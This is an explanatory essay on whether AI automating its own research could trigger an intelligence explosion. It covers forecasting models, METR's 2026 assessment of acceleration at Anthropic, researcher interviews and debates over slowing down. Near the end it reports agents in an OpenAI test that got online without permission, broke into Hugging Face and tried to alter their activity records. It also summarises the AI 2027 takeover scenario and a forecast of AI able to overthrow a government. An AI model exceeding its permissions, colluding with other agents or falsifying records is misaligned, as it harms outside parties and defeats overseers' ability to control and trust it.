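4. AI approaches some limit, and improvement levels off.

The limit might be well below the best intelligence that physics allows. For example, AI could run out of training data on skills that people rarely write down, or turn out to need a completely different design. Ord also points out that models like those from Forethought mostly describe AI getting cheaper to run. Even unlimited cheap computing might not help with work where it's hard to check whether an answer is good.

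His argument is a strong reason to reject forecasts of infinite progress by a particular date, though few researchers believed them anyway. It isn't a reason to be less concerned because, as Ord says, if AI made research ten times faster and the pace never increased again, it would still bring a decade of progress every year.

It also makes *r* less useful as a warning sign. Returns could stay above 1 for two years and then fall, or start below 1 and rise when somebody finds a better method. Measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion, but they can't prove that one has begun or rule one out. Ord suggests that AI companies should also report how long each repetition of the loop takes, especially the training.

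### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Using a single value of *r* means assuming that a thousand mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, thinks this is implausible. In the standard models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

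Tadepalli therefore separates two ways AI can speed up research. It can become more capable and do a larger share of the tasks, or it can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which limit the gain as in the slow-task calculation. If it becomes more capable but no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. In the long run, the slower kind of improvement determines the overall rate of progress, and an explosion needs returns above 1 for both.

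For efficiency, he compared recent progress with the growth in research staff at leading AI companies. The amount of work AI systems can do with the same computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimated from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributed a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. His estimate of the returns was 3.45,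 with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from these ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. This shows that the historical data are compatible with either outcome, but he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, so he thinks it is more likely to hold AI research back. Better data on efficiency would also help most. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

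The result for capability is less secure than it looks because it assumes that the longest tasks are the hardest for AI. An experienced scientist may need only ten minutes to decide which idea is worth six months of work, yet AI could master many week-long programming jobs before it could make that decision well. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. If either research judgement or computing power is a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than his simulations suggest.

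AI companies were already using their systems to speed up research in 2026, so a version of the loop existed. An intelligence explosion would require the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded that it was not yet self-sustaining.

### What AI researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

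Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects alone. One academic expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process.

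Almost all of them were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating AI research, but they disagreed widely about when it might come and how fast it would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, which gives their opinion more weight, but they may also have joined because they already expected dramatic progress.

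The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. They found some invitees through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts, so people with a strong interest in the subject were probably more likely to take part. The interviews took place before the sudden change in expert opinion in early 2026.

The interviews are more useful as evidence of how companies might behave. Twenty interviewees gave a clear view on whether a company would release AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Ten expected the company to keep it for itself, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government action.

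The most common reason for secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Ten people also mentioned the shortage of chips, because a company can't use the same computing power to serve customers and to run its own research. Ten gave money as a reason to release. A startup founder argued that AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors.

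If companies keep these systems to themselves, people outside may notice very little while AI research speeds up. They would see the result only when a company released it, so a year of fast but steady improvement would look like a sudden jump.

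## 2026: the measurements and the argument over them

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company accepted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were also producing about eight times as much code as before they used AI agents, although the company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March Anthropic had asked 130 employees how much a new version of Claude, Mythos Preview, increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower.

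Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, thought the tools were very unlikely to be worth that much. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, saying that the company had asked too few people and that the questions were too coarse.

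Kwa (2026) argued in July that the code figure alone implied a large effect. In every standard economic model he tried, eight times as much code meant researchers were more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Kwa had assumed that each line was as useful and concise as before, but if Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, eight times the code is only 2.7 times the work. Demirer's study of GitHub developers had also found a far smaller rise in releases than in code.

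Anthropic published a more direct measure in September. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share of research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and none had reached AL5. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's busiest internal platform.

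If Claude did its 26% instantly and people got no help with the rest, the whole job would take 74% as long, so the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together, and the index doesn't show how much time AI saves on those. Anthropic also acknowledged that companies have no standard way to measure this, and that having AI systems rate AI's work is risky.

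OpenAI made a similar announcement that month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system can save a lot of time, but it needs supervision. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

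### The September paper

Later in September, 22 researchers argued that an intelligence explosion should be taken seriously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems were on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. The group includes Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

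Chan and colleagues begin with the number of researchers. If AI could do research as well as an expert and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Conversely, they write, AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers.

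The comparison is weaker than it looks, because research has diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues account for this using central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

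This does not independently support Forethought's forecast, because both rely on the work of Ho and Whitfill, and Davidson and Eth helped write the paper. The finding also depends heavily on the condition that nothing else gets in the way.

A shortage of data could be an obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of AI progress. In mathematics and programming, developers can already get round this by having a system make its own attempts, check whether they work and learn from the results. Much of AI research is similar, because an agent can change some code and see whether the resulting system performs better. Experiments in biology can take longer, since a researcher may have to wait weeks for cells to grow.

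Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether useful experiments need more computing power as the largest systems grow, or which research tasks will be hardest to hand over to AI. Chan and colleagues say that the productivity gains from AI were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

They are more certain that an explosion would be dangerous. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into each person. If people stopped doing AI research, they might also lose the skills needed to spot faults in it. A government or company with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one before anyone else reacted.

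Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because of slow experiments, supply chains and regulation. They still want governments to prepare before an explosion begins, since a parliament could not keep up with one. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their software is improving.

### METR goes inside Anthropic

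METR had already begun to collect such information. Its staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and on 5 November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

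METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw figures that companies normally keep secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a long commentary by the blogger thezvi, lists many of them, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, the code each team had written and spending on AI agents. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

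The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| What METR compared or judged | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
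| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic in October 2026 | about 2, but perhaps nearer 1.3 or 3 |

A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The 1.1 in the second row is a reason for caution, because it would mean that Anthropic made hardly any more progress than usual. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most but not all of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

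The newest models noticeably affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The technical document released with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included the unreleased models. thezvi notes that if we look only at models the public can use, we can argue that the pace jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise did not change. A year is also a short period for measuring a trend, so the next two or three models could change the estimate considerably.

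METR offers two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may prepare their models more closely for the tests, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide to real ability. These explanations have opposite implications for how fast AI was improving, and the published figures don't show which is right.

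### How much of it was AI

A company can improve its models faster without a loop, for example by hiring better people or having a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

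The 80% is a judgement, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done that year without AI. Human work may have caused most of the first speed-up, with AI becoming the main cause later. METR's view that AI's contribution had grown over time is consistent with this, but it is a more complicated explanation than AI improving and research then speeding up.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. People using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company as much. The two figures are compatible if the employees were thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI. Someone who is 12 times as fast at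 55% of the work, and no faster at the rest, finishes all of it twice as fast.

METR heard that most of the gain came from AI helping people rather than working alone, though there were signs that this would soon change. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. If METR were sure of this, it would answer one of the main objections to an explosion, but METR said it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it saw more data.

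The index could also mislead in either direction. It mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. But if AI kept taking over more of the research, an estimate of recent progress would be too low for the months ahead.

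### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose the removals. It acknowledged that the removals force the public to rely on its judgement more than they should.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report of the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

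His reason is plausible. If METR had found a method that made research faster, publishing it could make the problem worse. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it other reasons to withhold such information, and an outsider can't tell why each removal was made.

Anthropic seems to have understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it published a document saying that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the document had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

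The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it mattered for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is much less useful if it comes after the threshold has been crossed, and only because an outsider asked to see the private figures.

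Anthropic has since given outsiders more freedom. In October it gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, but Anthropic can still remove certain details, such as how a model is built.

### Back to 2027

The strongest reaction came from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo and known for *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean and published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Early in 2027, OpenBrain has AI that programs better than any person, and China steals a copy of one of its models. By late summer the AI is better at research than the company's staff, and by the end of the year the AI is superintelligent.

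The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, America and China race ahead with machines whose goals nobody has checked properly, and the machines kill almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can understand, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The group meant the story as a concrete illustration of what might happen, and its members later expected events to unfold more slowly.

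On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its artificial ones. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

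They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Treating AI's share as 80% of a doubling gives the same result, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. By their estimate, this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The 1.7 figure also means AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that, because progress depends on chips and experiments as well as people.

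Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways.

| What they extended into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much work AI leads | late 2027 |
| The speed-up that comes with each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
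| Their own model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look because most of them use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. The February date moves later if the model must also match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Such a large mismatch may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. If the 1.4 for all developers is more accurate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's effect is only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model had been too slow, and said they couldn't yet explain why.

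thezvi had expected something like METR's result and wondered why so many researchers had not. Greenblatt, one of those researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's figures and found that AI might be doing nearly all the company's research by the end of 2027. This projection holds only if the hardest tasks are automated about as quickly as the first 26%, and the slow-task calculation gives good reason to watch the last few per cent most closely.

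Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there would be AI able to overthrow a government, whether or not it would try. The forecast is striking because he argued in 2018 that the world economy would probably speed up visibly first, and it had not.

### Nine minutes at Google

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, saw no intelligence explosion in the same year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he examined real tasks inside the AI companies rather than benchmarks. Systems succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He read OpenAI's results on research tasks as flat.

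These figures are much shorter than the hours or days of the research tasks that Chan and colleagues describe AI completing. Part of the difference comes from the standard of success. If a system is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task, it can manage tasks about three times as long at a 50% success rate as at 80%. On that assumption, 16 minutes at 80% becomes about 50 minutes at 50%, and 9 becomes about 28.

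Most of the rest probably comes from differences between benchmark tasks and tasks at work. A benchmark task has clear instructions, everything needed to complete it and an automatic check at the end. A task at work may depend on a colleague's earlier decision or an unwritten standard that everyone in the team knows, so a model can get much better at benchmark tasks and still fail at work.

METR and Naam also measured different things. METR estimated how fast test scores were rising, while Naam's figures of 9 and 16 minutes are the lengths of tasks AI could handle. Scores could be rising faster than before even if AI could still handle only short tasks.

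AI that can be trusted only with short tasks can still make a person much faster. Suppose a researcher divides eight hours of work into thirty 16-minute tasks and gives them to an AI system, which gets 24 right. If the researcher spends four minutes explaining and checking each task and does the six failures by hand, the work takes 3 hours and 36 minutes. That is 2.2 times as fast, even though the system can't reliably do half an hour's work. If explaining and checking takes 12 minutes per task, almost all of the gain disappears.

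METR's result and Naam's can therefore both be right. Together they suggest that the gains in 2026 depended on people dividing up the work and checking it. An intelligence explosion would need AI to do much more of that itself. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI was close to doing so, but they don't show how long it will take to get there.

### Money and other explanations

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano pointed to how much companies were spending. If a company has to keep raising its budget to maintain the pace, its fast progress may come more from investors' money than from its AI systems. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but a company can also spend more on staff, on experiments and on running thousands of agents.

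Revenue helps to pay for this, and it was growing faster every year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. This could have happened without either of the two main companies growing faster than before. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

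Growth at that rate can't last long, because two more years of it would multiply revenue by 64. If money is the main cause of the acceleration, progress should slow when the money stops growing so fast, unless AI has made research much cheaper by then.

Ege Erdil, who had found explosive economic growth plausible in 2023, debated the question with Kokotajlo. Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so to reach 50% he would need evidence four times as likely if an explosion happens before 2029 as if it doesn't.

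METR's report is probably not strong evidence of a coming intelligence explosion. Research should speed up before an explosion, but also if AI becomes a very good assistant and then runs into tasks it can't do. A second doubling of the pace without a large increase in staff, chips or spending would better distinguish the two. Even Erdil's 20% is a high probability for an event that could put people's control of the world at risk.

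### Whether to slow down

On 12 September, while METR was still at work in his company, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research would have time to catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supported him. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, and President Donald Trump did not.

Amodei was asking for everyone to slow down together, so it was not necessarily hypocritical that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If one company stops alone, its competitors may take the lead, which is the same difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues describe for firms that keep human managers. His proposal would need some way to check that everyone was keeping to it. METR's visit suggests this would be hard, since eleven weeks of unusual access produced an estimate that could be anything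 from 1.3 to 3.

Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand METR's full report, so that at least someone outside the company could see the evidence without it being revealed to competitors.

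The economics writer Noah Smith thinks the debate about an explosion may matter less than it seems, and there is a good case for that. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 agents work separately on tests of their hacking skills. The agents built a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. None of this required an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could also bring machines more capable than people, though later.

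But extra time matters a great deal to anyone who has to prepare, as Bostrom pointed out about slow take-offs. If the pace of progress doubles, a dangerous ability that was ten years away is only five years away.
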